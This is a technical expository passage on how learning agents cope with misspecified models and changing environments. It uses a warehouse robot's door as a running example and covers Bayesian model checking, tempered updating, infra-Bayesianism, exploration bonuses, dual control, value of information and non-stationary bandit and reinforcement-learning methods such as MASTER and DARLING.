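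The inspector can take the new hypothesis's prior out of the catch-all and then apply the old evidence to it. Contaminated strips would always test positive, so even with a prior of only 1%, the contamination hypothesis ends up with a probability of about 98%. The relative odds of the two original hypotheses don't change. Until somebody proposes a new hypothesis, Wenmackers and Romeijn either leave the catch-all's probability as an unknown symbol or calculate everything on the assumption that one of the listed hypotheses is true. Either way, the inspector knows how the listed hypotheses compare but not how likely it is that all of them are wrong.

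The robot could get a figure by making its catch-all more definite. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability to "some other constant rate" and treats all rates as equally plausible. The typical run of 100 pushes then raises that probability to over 99.9%. This works well for the 80% door, but the robot has only added one more hypothesis, and the door that fails on every fifth push is still outside its list.

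Sterkenburg and de Heide show that an endless supply of new hypotheses can also stop an agent from converging on the truth, even after it has listed the correct hypothesis. In their example, the agent has done so, and one outcome has a true probability of 90%. Somebody repeatedly proposes a new hypothesis on which the other outcome is certain to come next. If the agent gives each new hypothesis a probability of 15%, it keeps predicting that other outcome with a probability of at least 15%, when the right figure is 10%. The problem can't arise if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving.

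De Heide's chapter offers a version that restores convergence by limiting the priors of new hypotheses and not counting old evidence in their favour. This protects the agent from hypotheses tailored to past data. It would also stop the inspector from counting her five positive tests towards the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated, so she would have to gather fresh evidence. The same choice arises when a robot's designer adds a camera fault to its hypotheses after a morning of failures. If those failures count as evidence, the robot can attribute them to the camera at once, but it will also more easily accept explanations invented after the fact.

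### Checking the model's predictions

An agent can find out that its model is missing something without having a hypothesis about what it is. In 1980 the statistician George Box argued that scientists need two kinds of inference. They use Bayes' rule to estimate quantities within a model, and they criticize the model by asking whether the data would be surprising if the model were true. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defended a similar view in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013). They treat a model as a conjecture to test and don't think a high posterior probability can show that it is true.

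Their favoured method is the posterior predictive check. The analyst fits the model, uses it to simulate many new sets of data, and compares them with the real data. The robot would simulate thousands of runs of 100 pushes from its current beliefs, which give the 95% hypothesis a probability of 99.5%. About 199 in every 200 runs come from that hypothesis and average five failures, while the rest come from the 50% hypothesis and average 50. Almost none has close to 20 failures, as the real run did. The robot can therefore conclude that neither rate is right, despite its confidence in the 95% hypothesis.

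The check can't supply a better hypothesis, so a person or another part of the system has to propose one. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that a new theory will typically come up when the evidence is very improbable under all the current ones, so a failed check could be the signal to look beyond the robot's list. Searching only after a failed check would also introduce fewer false hypotheses. Sterkenburg and de Heide worry about having too many of these, but they also warn that an agent that stops searching too soon may be left with a poor hypothesis.

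The check can detect only errors that affect the quantity it compares. Suppose the robot considers every constant success rate, but the door fails on exactly every fifth push. After 100 pushes the fitted rate is about 80%, so simulated runs contain about 20 failures, as the real one did. A check on the number of failures will pass however wrong the model is in other respects, because the robot has already used that number to fit the rate. A check on consecutive failures would be more likely to reveal the error, because the real record contains none. If 20 failures were placed at random among 100 pushes, there would be less than a 1% chance that no two were adjacent. But the robot would need to include this check, and each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm.

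With enough data, the robot will also detect errors that don't matter. If the door's true rate were 94%, 10,000 pushes would produce about 600 failures instead of the 500 the model predicts. That difference is far too large to be chance, but the average trip would be only about a quarter of a second longer than predicted. When a check fails, the robot should therefore estimate how much the error affects its decisions before changing anything.

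### Slower updating

Some statisticians have changed Bayes' rule itself. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that misspecification could do more damage than Berk's result might suggest. They used linear regression, one of the simplest statistical methods, with a model that assumed all data points were equally noisy when some were noisier than others. As the data accumulated, belief shifted to increasingly worse and more complex models.

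The door example shows the cause on a small scale. If the robot gave the 95% hypothesis twice the weight of the 50% one, its average prediction would be exactly 80%, so two wrong hypotheses can together predict better than either alone. But Bayes' rule moves the weights towards a single hypothesis, and in the typical run the prediction soon rises to 95%. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, the average prediction was likewise much closer to the truth than the individual models in it.

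Their remedy is to raise each likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule. An η of 1 gives the ordinary rule, and smaller values reduce the effect of every observation. If the robot sets η to 0.1, a failed push multiplies the odds of the fault by 1.26 instead of 10. The typical run then favours 95% by only 1.7 to 1, and a robot that started from even odds gives the next push a 78% chance of success. A run with 24 failures favours the fault by 1.9 to 1 instead of 650 to 1.

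A small η slows learning when the agent's hypotheses are right. If the door really has dropped to 50%, the robot needs ten times as many pushes to become equally sure of it. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore use a method called SafeBayes, which learns η from the data and tends to choose small values once the trouble appears. It gave encouraging results on their regression problems, but they acknowledge in a supplement to the paper that it cannot handle some kinds of misspecification. Bervoets, Faure and Renou also find that departing from Bayes' rule may benefit an agent that learns on its own, in a setting like Berk's where all the agent's hypotheses may be false.

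Slower updating delays the robot's false certainty about the 80% door but doesn't prevent it. With η fixed at 0.1, 1,000 pushes have the same effect as 100 did before, so after a typical run of 1,000 the robot favours 95% by 200 to 1. The delay is useful if the robot spends it checking its predictions or looking for a better hypothesis.

### Sets of models

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy took a different approach in infra-Bayesianism, a theory she began to publish with Alexander Appel in 2020. In ordinary Bayesian learning, each hypothesis has to assign a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it can leave open whatever the agent has no model for. For example, it could require every second observation to follow a certain rule and place no restriction on the rest. The agent judges each plan by its lowest expected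 reward under any distribution in the set.

For the door, a hypothesis might be that each push succeeds with a probability between 60% and 95%, which may vary in any way from push to push. This covers both the 80% door and a door whose success rate depends on the weather within those limits. The robot doesn't have to know what determines the rate. In the worst case, the short route averages 43 seconds, so the robot chooses it over the 45-second route.

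Updating a set of distributions is harder than updating a single prior. If the agent applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set and then plans for the worst one, it may abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt earlier, because a different distribution has become the worst. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by attaching to each distribution an extra term that records how much expected reward depended on the events that didn't happen. This keeps the agent's plans consistent over time but makes the mathematics more complicated.

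Infra-Bayesianism's guarantees are weaker than the ordinary ones but apply more widely. For suitable classes of hypotheses, if the true environment fits one of the agent's sets, the agent will eventually do about as well as the plan with the best worst case in that set. The environment must still fit one of the sets. A door that fails on every fifth push doesn't fit the 60% to 95% set, because its chance of opening is 0% on every fifth push and 100% on the others.

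A wider set is more likely to include the truth, but it makes the agent more cautious. If the robot widened the range to 50%, the worst case for the short route would become 50 seconds. The robot would then take the long route and lose ten seconds a trip with the 80% door. A set that allows anything would give it no reason to prefer one door to another. The designer has to decide how wide to make the set, much as the designer of a change detector has to choose the smallest change worth detecting.

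### When the concepts stop applying

Each of these repairs assumes that the robot can still describe its observations in the old terms. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described what happens when it can't, which he called model splintering. An agent learns concepts in familiar conditions, where the things it associates with each concept occur together. In new conditions, those things no longer occur together, and it becomes unclear what the concept refers to.

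Suppose the warehouse replaces the swing door with a revolving one. A push now turns the door a little, and the robot gets through if it keeps walking. The door is never fully open or fully closed, so a success rate for "open" has no clear meaning. If the camera's software still has to report "open" or "closed", the robot may fit the number of reported failures quite well with some rate between 50% and 95%, and a predictive check on that number could pass. The robot would be better off with a new description of the door than with a more accurate rate.

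Armstrong was particularly concerned with goals, because designers define them in terms of the same concepts. If the robot earns a reward each time it "opens the door", the revolving door makes both its predictions and its goal unclear. The robot can learn how the new door moves by observing it more, but it can't learn what the designer would have wanted to reward that way. Armstrong suggested that an agent try to recognize such situations and then act conservatively or ask people for guidance.

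## Checking for changes the agent would not otherwise see

As earlier examples showed, a robot that wrongly gives up on the door stops collecting the evidence that would correct it. The same thing can happen when the robot is right to give up at first. Suppose the door breaks and the robot takes the long route from then on. If a mechanic repairs the door a week later, the short route is again 14 seconds faster, but the robot no longer pushes the door. Nothing it observes on the long route contradicts its model, so it could keep going that way for years.

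An agent that always follows its best plan will soon notice a new obstacle on its usual path, but it may never notice a new shortcut. If its model overestimates the chance that the door will open, the best plan leads to the door, and the failed pushes are evidence against the model. If the model underestimates that chance, the best plan avoids the door, so the agent gets no new evidence about it. More planning doesn't help, because every rollout through the door uses the old estimate. A change detector doesn't help either, because it has no new pushes to test.

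### Sutton's exploration bonus

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990), Sutton tested both cases with small mazes. The agent, Dyna-Q, earned a reward of 1 each time it reached the goal, then returned to the start. It kept an estimate of future reward for every move in every square. After each real move, it also updated these estimates from ten moves imagined with its learned model. A second version, Dyna-Q+, added a bonus for moves it had not made in a long time.

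In the first test, Sutton closed a short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Both versions reliably found the new path about 800 steps later. In the second test, both versions had 3,000 steps to learn a long path. Sutton then opened a shortcut without changing the long path, and only Dyna-Q+ found it.

Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus of ε√n to the reward of each imagined move, where n is the number of steps since the agent last made that move in that square and ε is a small constant. Planning carries the bonus's effect back to earlier squares, so the agent may cross the whole maze to test one neglected move. When the agent actually makes the move, n returns to zero.

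Suppose the warehouse robot's bonus, in seconds, is the square root of the number of trips since it last tried the door. The robot believes the short route takes 50 seconds and the long one 45, so it tries the door again after 25 trips, when the bonus reaches five seconds. If it expected to lose 20 seconds by trying, it would wait 400 trips. The wait grows with the square of the expected loss, so the larger the expected loss from each check, the less time the robot expects to lose per trip on average.

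This checking reduces reward when nothing has changed. Before the shortcut opened, Dyna-Q+ earned reward at a slightly lower rate than the version without the bonus, and Sutton noted that it would eventually do worse overall in a world that never changes. He suggested that a second learning process could adjust ε to how variable the environment is.

The square root suits some kinds of change better than others. If the force at the hinge drifts randomly, as in the Kalman filter example, the standard deviation of the drift since the last reading grows with the square root of the number of pushes. If the world changes abruptly at a constant hazard rate, the probability of a change rises almost in proportion to the time at first, then levels off near 100%, while Sutton's bonus grows without limit. In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) gave such bonuses a sounder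 basis by calculating them from an explicit statistical model of the agent's uncertainty, and compared the result with Dyna in mazes with movable barriers.

Sutton's bonus also does not depend on how likely something is to change or how much the agent would gain if it did. A robot with this bonus would drive into every concrete wall from time to time to check whether it could now get through. Such checks are practical in a maze with a few dozen squares, and Sutton acknowledged that his mazes were small enough to explore completely. For a robot arm, which almost never repeats a movement exactly, the designer would also have to decide which movements count as the same.

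The more serious problem is that the bonus can encourage dangerous moves. In Dyna-Q+, the model predicted that a move the agent had never made would earn nothing and leave the agent where it was. That is harmless in a maze, but a warehouse robot with the same model would predict no harm from driving into a stairwell for the first time, and the bonus for doing so would grow every day.

### The same test with a neural-network model

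Neural-network models have not removed the problem. In an experiment first published in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023), agents learned to walk around a pool of lava to reach a goal, because touching the lava destroyed them. The experimenters then made the lava harmless without signalling the change. One of the agents was DreamerV2, the predecessor of the DreamerV3 agent that Domberg and Schildbach used as a monitor. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) reports that DreamerV2 never found the shortcut across the lava in 2.5 million further steps, and that repeated runs ended the same way. Its scores imply that it kept taking about 22 steps to reach the goal when 6 would have been enough.

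After the lava became harmless, it was still deadly in DreamerV2's imagined rollouts, and the policy trained only on those rollouts. The old path still reached the goal, so no new experience corrected the model and the policy stayed the same. When the experimenters instead made harmless lava deadly, DreamerV2 adapted after about a million steps.

PPO, a widely used model-free method, and WorldCloner, which describes the world with explicit rules, both found the shortcut because their behaviour always varied a little. Both took more than 25,000 steps to react to it, but then adapted much faster than they had to deadly lava. PPO needed 139,000 steps for the shortcut and 2.1 million for the lava. Learning a way around the lava was harder, but the agents ran into it without having to look for it.

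Methods designed to encourage exploration don't reliably find such changes. In *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024), several of them, including the well-known ICM and NGU, did not consistently find the harmless lava. Engineers also commonly reduce an agent's exploration as it masters a task. The paper's experiments did not include this reduction, and according to the paper, most or all of the methods compared might have ignored the shortcut if they had.

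### Acting to gain and acting to learn

Control engineers had a theory of this problem long before Dyna. In 1960 and 1961, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that an action can change both the state of a system and how much the controller will learn about it. He called control that takes both effects into account dual control. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) explains that an ordinary adaptive controller learns from past observations, while a dual controller also takes into account what its next actions would let it observe.

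A simplified version of their example shows the conflict. A machine is at distance x from its target, and a command u moves it:

new distance = x + b × u + noise

The controller doesn't know b, the strength of the motor. It has an estimate μ with variance σ². If it treats the estimate as exact, which engineers call certainty equivalence, it chooses u = −x/μ. If it minimizes the expected squared distance after the next step, it chooses the more cautious u = −μx/(μ² + σ²). Suppose that x, μ and the variance of the noise are all 1, and that the controller is very unsure of the motor, with σ² at 99:

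| Command | Expected squared distance after the step | Variance of the motor estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 (cautious) | 1.99 | 98 |
| −0.1 | 2.80 | 50 |
| −1 (certainty equivalence) | 100 | 1 |

The cautious controller hardly moves, so it learns little and has the same reason to be cautious at the next step. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon. The certainty-equivalent controller learns a great deal, but only by accident, and it incurs a very large loss. A dual controller might choose something like −0.1, which is slightly worse now but halves the variance for later steps.

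Bar-Shalom and Tse measured the benefit in a two-step control problem in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (1976). They compared five methods in seven cases, averaging 10,000 simulated runs for each. In one case the controller's estimate of b was zero, so it could not predict which way a command would push the system. Four methods therefore did nothing at the first step, learned nothing, and had an average cost of 24.10. The fifth, an approximation to dual control, gave a sizeable first command to learn the direction, and its average cost was 18.70. The best possible first command would have given a cost of 17.60.

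In the other six cases, a cautious controller that made no allowance for learning performed better than the approximate dual controller. Its ordinary commands already provided some information about b, and having only two steps left little time to use any more. Deliberate probing is most useful when normal behaviour provides no evidence, as when an agent avoids a blocked path.

Exact dual control is rarely possible, because the controller has to plan over everything it might come to believe as well as everything that might happen. Klenske and Hennig could compute their example exactly for only two steps, and even then they needed simulation. In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) derived an explicit solution for a class of linear systems with one input, where the controller plans for the worst case. The controller adds random variation to its commands while it has too little data,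 then stops and acts on its estimates. It can stop because the dynamics in this problem never change. If they could, the controller would have to start probing again from time to time.

### When a check is worth its cost

For a single check, the calculation can be much simpler. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after seeing the result instead of before. If no possible result would change the agent's choice, the value is zero. For example, the long route is better unless the door opens on more than 57% of pushes, so the robot gains nothing by finding out whether the rate is 50% or 55%.

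Suppose that pallets block an aisle in the warehouse. Going to look takes the robot 10 steps, and if somebody has cleared the aisle, the robot will save 4 steps on each of its 100 remaining trips. The check costs 10 steps and could save 400, so it pays if the probability of a clear aisle is above 10/400, or 2.5%. If the hazard rate is 0.1% per trip, the probability that the aisle has opened within n trips is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which passes 2.5% after 26 trips without looking. The number of remaining trips makes a large difference:

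| Trips remaining | Probability needed | Trips without looking before a check pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 288 |
| 50 | 5% | 52 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 26 |
| 1,000 | 0.25% | 3 |

These thresholds compare checking now with never checking. The robot can also check later, and with 1,000 trips remaining it would be wasteful to look every third trip, which would add more than three steps per trip. If it checks every n trips, looking adds 10/n steps per trip. A newly opened aisle goes unnoticed for n/2 trips on average, which wastes about 0.001 × 4 × n/2 steps per trip. The total is lowest, at less than 0.3 steps per trip, when n is about 70.

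The same reasoning applies to the lava. If the lava was still deadly, testing it would have ended one attempt and lost DreamerV2 0.965 in reward. If it was harmless, the shorter path would have added about 0.026 to every later attempt. Even with a 1% chance that the lava had become harmless, a test would have raised the expected total reward if more than about 3,700 attempts remained. DreamerV2 made over 100,000 attempts in its 2.5 million steps.

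Sharing the result makes a check worthwhile at a much lower probability of change. If fifty robots use the warehouse and one reports what it finds to the rest, the possible saving is 20,000 steps, and the check is worthwhile at a probability of 0.05%.

### Checks that could do harm

A robot can carry on after losing ten steps to a check, but some checks could end its work altogether. *Novelty* tests in simulation hide this risk because a destroyed agent starts again. Klenske and Hennig point out that a controller in a single continuing trial can't rely on being returned to a familiar state. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) describes a small maze with three squares that an agent can enter but never leave. An agent that wandered around would probably get stuck in one of these squares before it had learned the maze.

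The robot can include such a risk when it estimates how many steps the check will take. If getting stuck between the pallets would use up 5,000 steps and has a 1% chance of happening, it adds 50 steps to the expected total. The check is then worthwhile only when the probability of a clear aisle is above 15%, which takes 163 trips instead of 26. But the 1% is an estimate from a model that may be out of date, and the robot may have little experience of getting stuck.

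A safer check is often available. If the robot can look into the aisle with its camera in one step, looking is worthwhile at a probability of 0.25% and has almost no chance of trapping it. When it has to make contact, it can push slowly, stop at the first resistance and keep its way back clear. A designer can also set a limit on risk and forbid any check that might exceed it, however much the robot could gain. With such a limit, the robot will never find out about some shortcuts.

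The robot can also ask a worker who walks past the aisle every day and might be right nine times out of ten. If the robot puts the chance that the aisle is clear at 2.5%, a report that it is clear raises that to about 19%, and a report that the pallets are still there lowers it to 0.3%. The robot should go and look only if the worker says the aisle is clear. Asking takes up the worker's time, so the robot still has to decide when it is worth doing.

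### Language-model agents that pay for checks

Software agents face the same choice when they can run a test or look something up before acting. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) studied how well language models decide when such checks are worthwhile. In their simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize. The model can guess immediately or open boxes first, but each box it opens multiplies the prize's value by a factor γ below 1. With two boxes and a prize initially worth 1, opening one box reveals where the prize is, so checking is worth γ and guessing is worth the probability that the prize is in the likelier box. The model should guess if that probability is higher than γ, and the same rule holds for more boxes.

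Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, followed the best policy in 23% of 100 problems, and in 94% when the researchers gave it the probability for each box. Much of the first result is unsurprising, since nobody can apply the rule without the probabilities. The second shows that even a small model can make the trade-off once it has them, provided it reasons before answering. When it had the probabilities but answered without reasoning, it followed the best policy only 20% of the time.

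In a more realistic task, the model had to write code to read a data file whose format it could only guess from the filename. It could test one feature of the format or run its code, and each action carried a penalty. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, whatever the relative sizes of the penalties. When a separate predictor supplied probabilities for the formats, the model adapted to the penalties and sometimes ran its code first. This raised the average reward after training only from 0.259 to 0.268, so always testing first worked fairly well in this task. Each file's format also stayed the same throughout. In a changing world, the probabilities would have to depend on the hazard rate and the time since the last check, as they did for the aisle.

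Training can also discourage checks. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) found that agents often fail to discover details of their environment, and attributes this to developers optimizing them to finish tasks in as few steps as possible. Some newer designs make exploration a separate activity. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) lets agents choose between probing and working on the task. The agent in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) explores before it receives any task, then summarizes what it found, including which actions failed, and consults the summary while it works. The summary describes the environment as it was during exploration, so on a long job the agent would need to explore again at intervals to find out what has changed.

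## How much old experience to discard after a change

Once the robot knows that its door has changed, it has to decide how many of the 10,000 pushes it recorded earlier to keep using. Keeping more of them reduces the variance (noise) in its estimate, but may add bias by pulling the estimate towards the door's old behaviour. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) describes this as a tension between remembering and forgetting.

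The rusting door gives the simplest example. It loses half a percentage point of reliability a month, or every 3,000 pushes. If the robot averages its last n pushes, the likely error from chance is about 22/√n percentage points. Those pushes are n/2 pushes old on average, so the estimate also lags behind by whatever the door has lost in that time:

| Pushes averaged | Error from chance | Error from lag | Combined error |
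|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.3 points | 0.03 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 3,000 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 30,000 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The best memory length here is about 3,200 pushes, or roughly a month. It shrinks less than proportionally as the door rusts faster. If the door rusted eight times as fast, the best memory would be a quarter as long.

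### Windows, discounting, restarts and stored models

A sliding window keeps the last W observations and drops the rest. Discounting instead multiplies the weight of every old observation by a factor γ, slightly below 1, each time a new one arrives. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) treats a window as an extreme form of discounting that gives observations full weight until they leave the window and zero weight afterward. The survey reports that windows did slightly better in early experiments.

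For the door, a window and a discount factor work nearly equally well. After the overnight fault, a robot with a window of 100 pushes switches to the long route after about 85 pushes. A robot with a discount factor of 0.98, which makes its estimate about equally steady, switches after about 92. The robot that weighted all its experience equally needed 53,000. The drawback of both faster methods is that the estimate's likely error stays near two percentage points however long the door works properly.

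An agent that restarts avoids that problem by keeping all its data until a change detector such as CUSUM raises an alarm, and then learning afresh. Its estimates become very precise in quiet periods, but a false alarm makes it discard good data. The agent also has to explore again after a restart. If the robot starts over with every success rate equally plausible and doesn't explore, it predicts that the door will open on 50% of pushes, takes the long route, and never learns whether the alarm was false.

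Discarding old experience is wasteful when old conditions return, as they do for the door that swells every winter. The robot can store its summer and winter models and switch between them, like the agent that Alegre and colleagues built. It then only has to recognize which condition it is in, which takes a handful of pushes, instead of learning a success rate from scratch. Each stored model takes up memory and gives the robot one more way to choose the wrong model. A model can also go out of date while unused, for example if the door swells a little more every year.

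### The variation budget

Theorists have worked out how much reward an agent must lose even with the best forgetting rule. They usually start with the multi-armed bandit, a decision problem with only one state. At each of T steps, the agent chooses one of K actions, called arms, and receives a random reward between 0 and 1. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with an agent that always chooses the arm that is currently best.

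Besbes and colleagues limit how much the world can change with a variation budget, V. At each step, they take the largest change in any arm's average reward, and the sum of these changes over all steps may not exceed V. A budget of 10 over 10,000 steps allows a steady drift of 0.001 per step, ten jumps of the largest possible size, or anything in between. They proved that no policy can guarantee a regret below the order of

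(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

and found a policy that achieves this rate up to a factor that grows with the logarithm of K. In a world that never changes, the corresponding rate is √T.

The proof uses an opponent who divides time into batches of Δ steps. In each batch, one arm chosen at random has an average reward ε higher than the others. If ε is about 1/√Δ, the agent can't reliably find the better arm before the batch ends, so it loses about ε × Δ, or √Δ, per batch. Nothing it learns carries over, because the next batch's arm is again chosen at random. Shorter batches increase the agent's total loss, but they also use up the variation budget faster, since each batch uses about ε. The budget allows batches as short as about (T/V)^(2/3) steps, which makes the total loss about V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) when the number of arms is small.

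The same length is the best window for the agent. With a window of W steps, the error from chance is about 1/√W. The world changes by V/T per step on average, so the error from outdated data is about VW/T. The two are equal when W is (T/V)^(2/3). If T is 10,000 and V is 10, the window should be about 100 steps, and each error is then about 0.1. The exponent is the one that governed the rusting door. Leaving out constants and the number of arms, the formulas give these values for 10,000 steps:

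| Variation budget | Best window | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 steps | 460 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 22 | 2,200 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 4,600 |

If V grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the agent never catches up with the world.

The formula covers the worst pattern of change that the budget allows. An agent can do better if it knows that the changes are few and sudden. With L − 1 changes over T steps, the best achievable regret is on the order of √(LT). For ten changes in 10,000 steps, that is about 330, compared with 1,000 from the formula. A restart suits this case better than a window because all the data since the last change remain valid.

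An agent designed for a fixed world does badly when the world changes. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that if a policy's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T, when nothing changes, its regret can be at least on the order of T/log T when sudden changes are possible. Such a policy is efficient in a fixed world because it rarely tries an arm that once looked inferior, but for the same reason it may take a very long time to notice that the arm has improved.

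The agent needs to know V to choose the window, but an agent facing unannounced changes rarely does. If the designer overestimates V eightfold in the example, the window shrinks to 25 steps and the error from chance doubles. Much of the later research has therefore looked for methods that achieve the same rates without requiring V.

### From bandits to reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020) extended the theory to problems with many states, using separate variation budgets for rewards and transition probabilities. Their agent estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from a sliding window of recent data, then acts on the most favourable model that is still plausible given those data. This optimism encourages exploration, since the agent either gets the reward the model predicted or learns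 that the model was wrong.

A plain sliding window is unreliable here because it can mix observations from different worlds into a model that describes none of them, a problem that does not arise with bandits. Suppose two doors connect the halves of the warehouse and exactly one works at any time. If the robot tried each door only while it was jammed, it will conclude from its records that it can hardly get across, although crossing was always easy. Cheung and colleagues prove that the longest journey in such a mixed model can take about as many steps as the window contains, even if every journey is short in each of the real worlds. They solve this by treating more models as plausible than the data alone would justify.

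With the budgets known, the regret of their method is at most of the order of

D × √A × S^(2/3) × B^(1/4) × T^(3/4)

where B is the sum of the two budgets, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions per state, and D is the length of the longest journey between two states by the best route. A second method achieves the same rate without knowing the budgets, by treating the choice of settings such as the window as a bandit problem in its own right.

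Such a guarantee has little practical value in short runs. In a tiny world with 10 states, 4 actions, journeys of at most 5 steps and a total budget of 10, the bound takes about 46 million steps to fall below T, the most the agent could lose, even without constants and logarithmic factors. The agent may do far better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Wei and Luo reported a stronger result in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021). Their method, MASTER, takes almost any learning algorithm that works well in a fixed world and adapts it to a changing one. According to their analysis, it reaches the best possible rate for bandits and several kinds of reinforcement learning without knowing how much the world will change.

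MASTER divides time into blocks and schedules fresh copies of the algorithm at random within each block, for stretches of different lengths. When copies overlap, the one with the shortest stretch chooses the action and the others pause. Each copy also gives an optimistic estimate of the best reward available. MASTER restarts if it finds either of two signs of change. If a copy earns much more over its stretch than the lowest estimate in the block, the world has probably improved. If the rewards in the block fall far short of the estimates, the world has probably got worse.

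### Why MASTER's tests never fired

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, asked how long a run has to be before these tests can detect anything. By their formulas, average rewards in a run of 100,000 steps would have to fall at least 11.5 below the estimates to set off the test for a worse world. Rewards and estimates both lie between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1.

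They put the minimum length at 1.24 billion steps, based on the test for a better world, which has the higher threshold. By the same formulas, the test for a worse world could in principle fire after about 80 million steps, but only with the largest possible drop in reward. With the settings Wei and Luo proposed for bandits, the minimum for a two-armed bandit is 143 billion steps. The regret bound also requires very long runs to be useful. For 100,000 steps, it is about 270 million, although the agent can lose at most 100,000. The bound exceeds the greatest possible loss until about 400 trillion steps.

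Simulations confirmed the calculation. Gerogiannis and colleagues ran MASTER on five-armed bandits for 100,000 steps, 4,000 times in each condition, and it never declared a change. It performed much like an algorithm that restarts with a 5% chance at every step. Agents that restarted when a statistical change detector fired did better. With about ten changes per run, one of them declared an average of 8.9 changes when the changes were large, but only 1.5 when the best arm's advantage was tiny. The best agents had no schedule for trying neglected arms, so their ordinary exploration seems to have been enough with only five arms.

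In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), from the same group, report a more basic fault, an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound. MASTER randomly chooses which copies to start. At one point the proof assumes an event that changes the probabilities of those choices, but keeps using the original probabilities. The group believes the error can't be repaired, which would leave the bound without a valid proof. It also calculates that MASTER's tests would need more than 10^19 episodes to trigger in reinforcement learning with a table of states. All of this criticism comes from one group, but anyone can check the threshold arithmetic in a few lines.

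They introduced a more modular alternative for bandits in *DAL* (2025). Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the current version in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*. It combines an ordinary learning algorithm, a change detector, and a schedule that regularly forces the agent to try a chosen set of actions. The detector splits each action's record at every possible point and compares the averages before and after the split, so it needs no description of the new world. When the detector signals a change, the agent erases everything it has learned and starts again. In tests on nine kinds of bandit problem, this approach did better than every competing method, including some that were given the amount of change in advance. The theoretical guarantee applies only if the changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart.

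DARLING applies the idea to reinforcement learning. It occasionally takes random actions for a whole episode and uses the results only to detect changes. When changes were sudden, it earned the most reward in all ten of the group's test worlds, in runs of 50,000 episodes that averaged up to 659 changes. Its guarantee requires that random actions reach every state often enough and that changes are well separated, but most of the experiments did not meet these conditions.

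It is less clear how much of this success comes from detecting changes. In a world with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the formula for DARLING's probing rate gives about one random episode in 2,600, or 19 in the whole run. Each provides ten observations, and there are 400 combinations of state, action and step to cover. The detector could hardly ever declare a change in a world of that size, so good results would have to come from the underlying learning algorithm. Counting the changes DARLING declares, as the group did for MASTER, would settle the question.

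### Local changes and the replay buffer

These wrappers restart the learner completely, so when one door breaks, the robot also loses what it knows about every other door. The test with two end points described earlier shows how hard it is for neural-network agents to forget only what has changed. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) adapted this test from neuroscience and called it Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA.

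In the original version of the LoCA test, the agent learns the task, sees the reward drop at one end point, and then trains on the whole space again. The LoCA regret measures how much of this last training the agent needs before it reliably goes to the other end point. A perfect model-based agent scores zero because it can work out the new route as soon as it has seen the changed reward. On a task in which a weak car has to climb a hill, MuZero's best score was about 2,200, compared with 7,300 for a simple model-free method, so MuZero had transferred only some of what it learned. PlaNet couldn't learn the original task, so it got no score.

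*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* simplified the test to pass or fail and traced the failures to planning and to data. Three agents that used tables instead of neural networks learned a small grid world almost equally fast, but only one adapted after the change. It predicted one step ahead and kept recalculating the value of randomly chosen states, so the changed reward came to be reflected in its values across the whole grid. Another agent with the same kind of model recalculated only the value of the state it was in and never updated the rest.

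The third agent predicted two steps ahead. What happens two steps later depends on the agent's next action, so its model's predictions reflected its old behavior as well as the world. Van Seijen and colleagues had found the same effect in a similar grid, where the LoCA regret was about 1,700 with a one-step model, 25,000 with a two-step model and 35,000 with a five-step model. The two-step and five-step models had, however, learned the task slightly faster when nothing changed.

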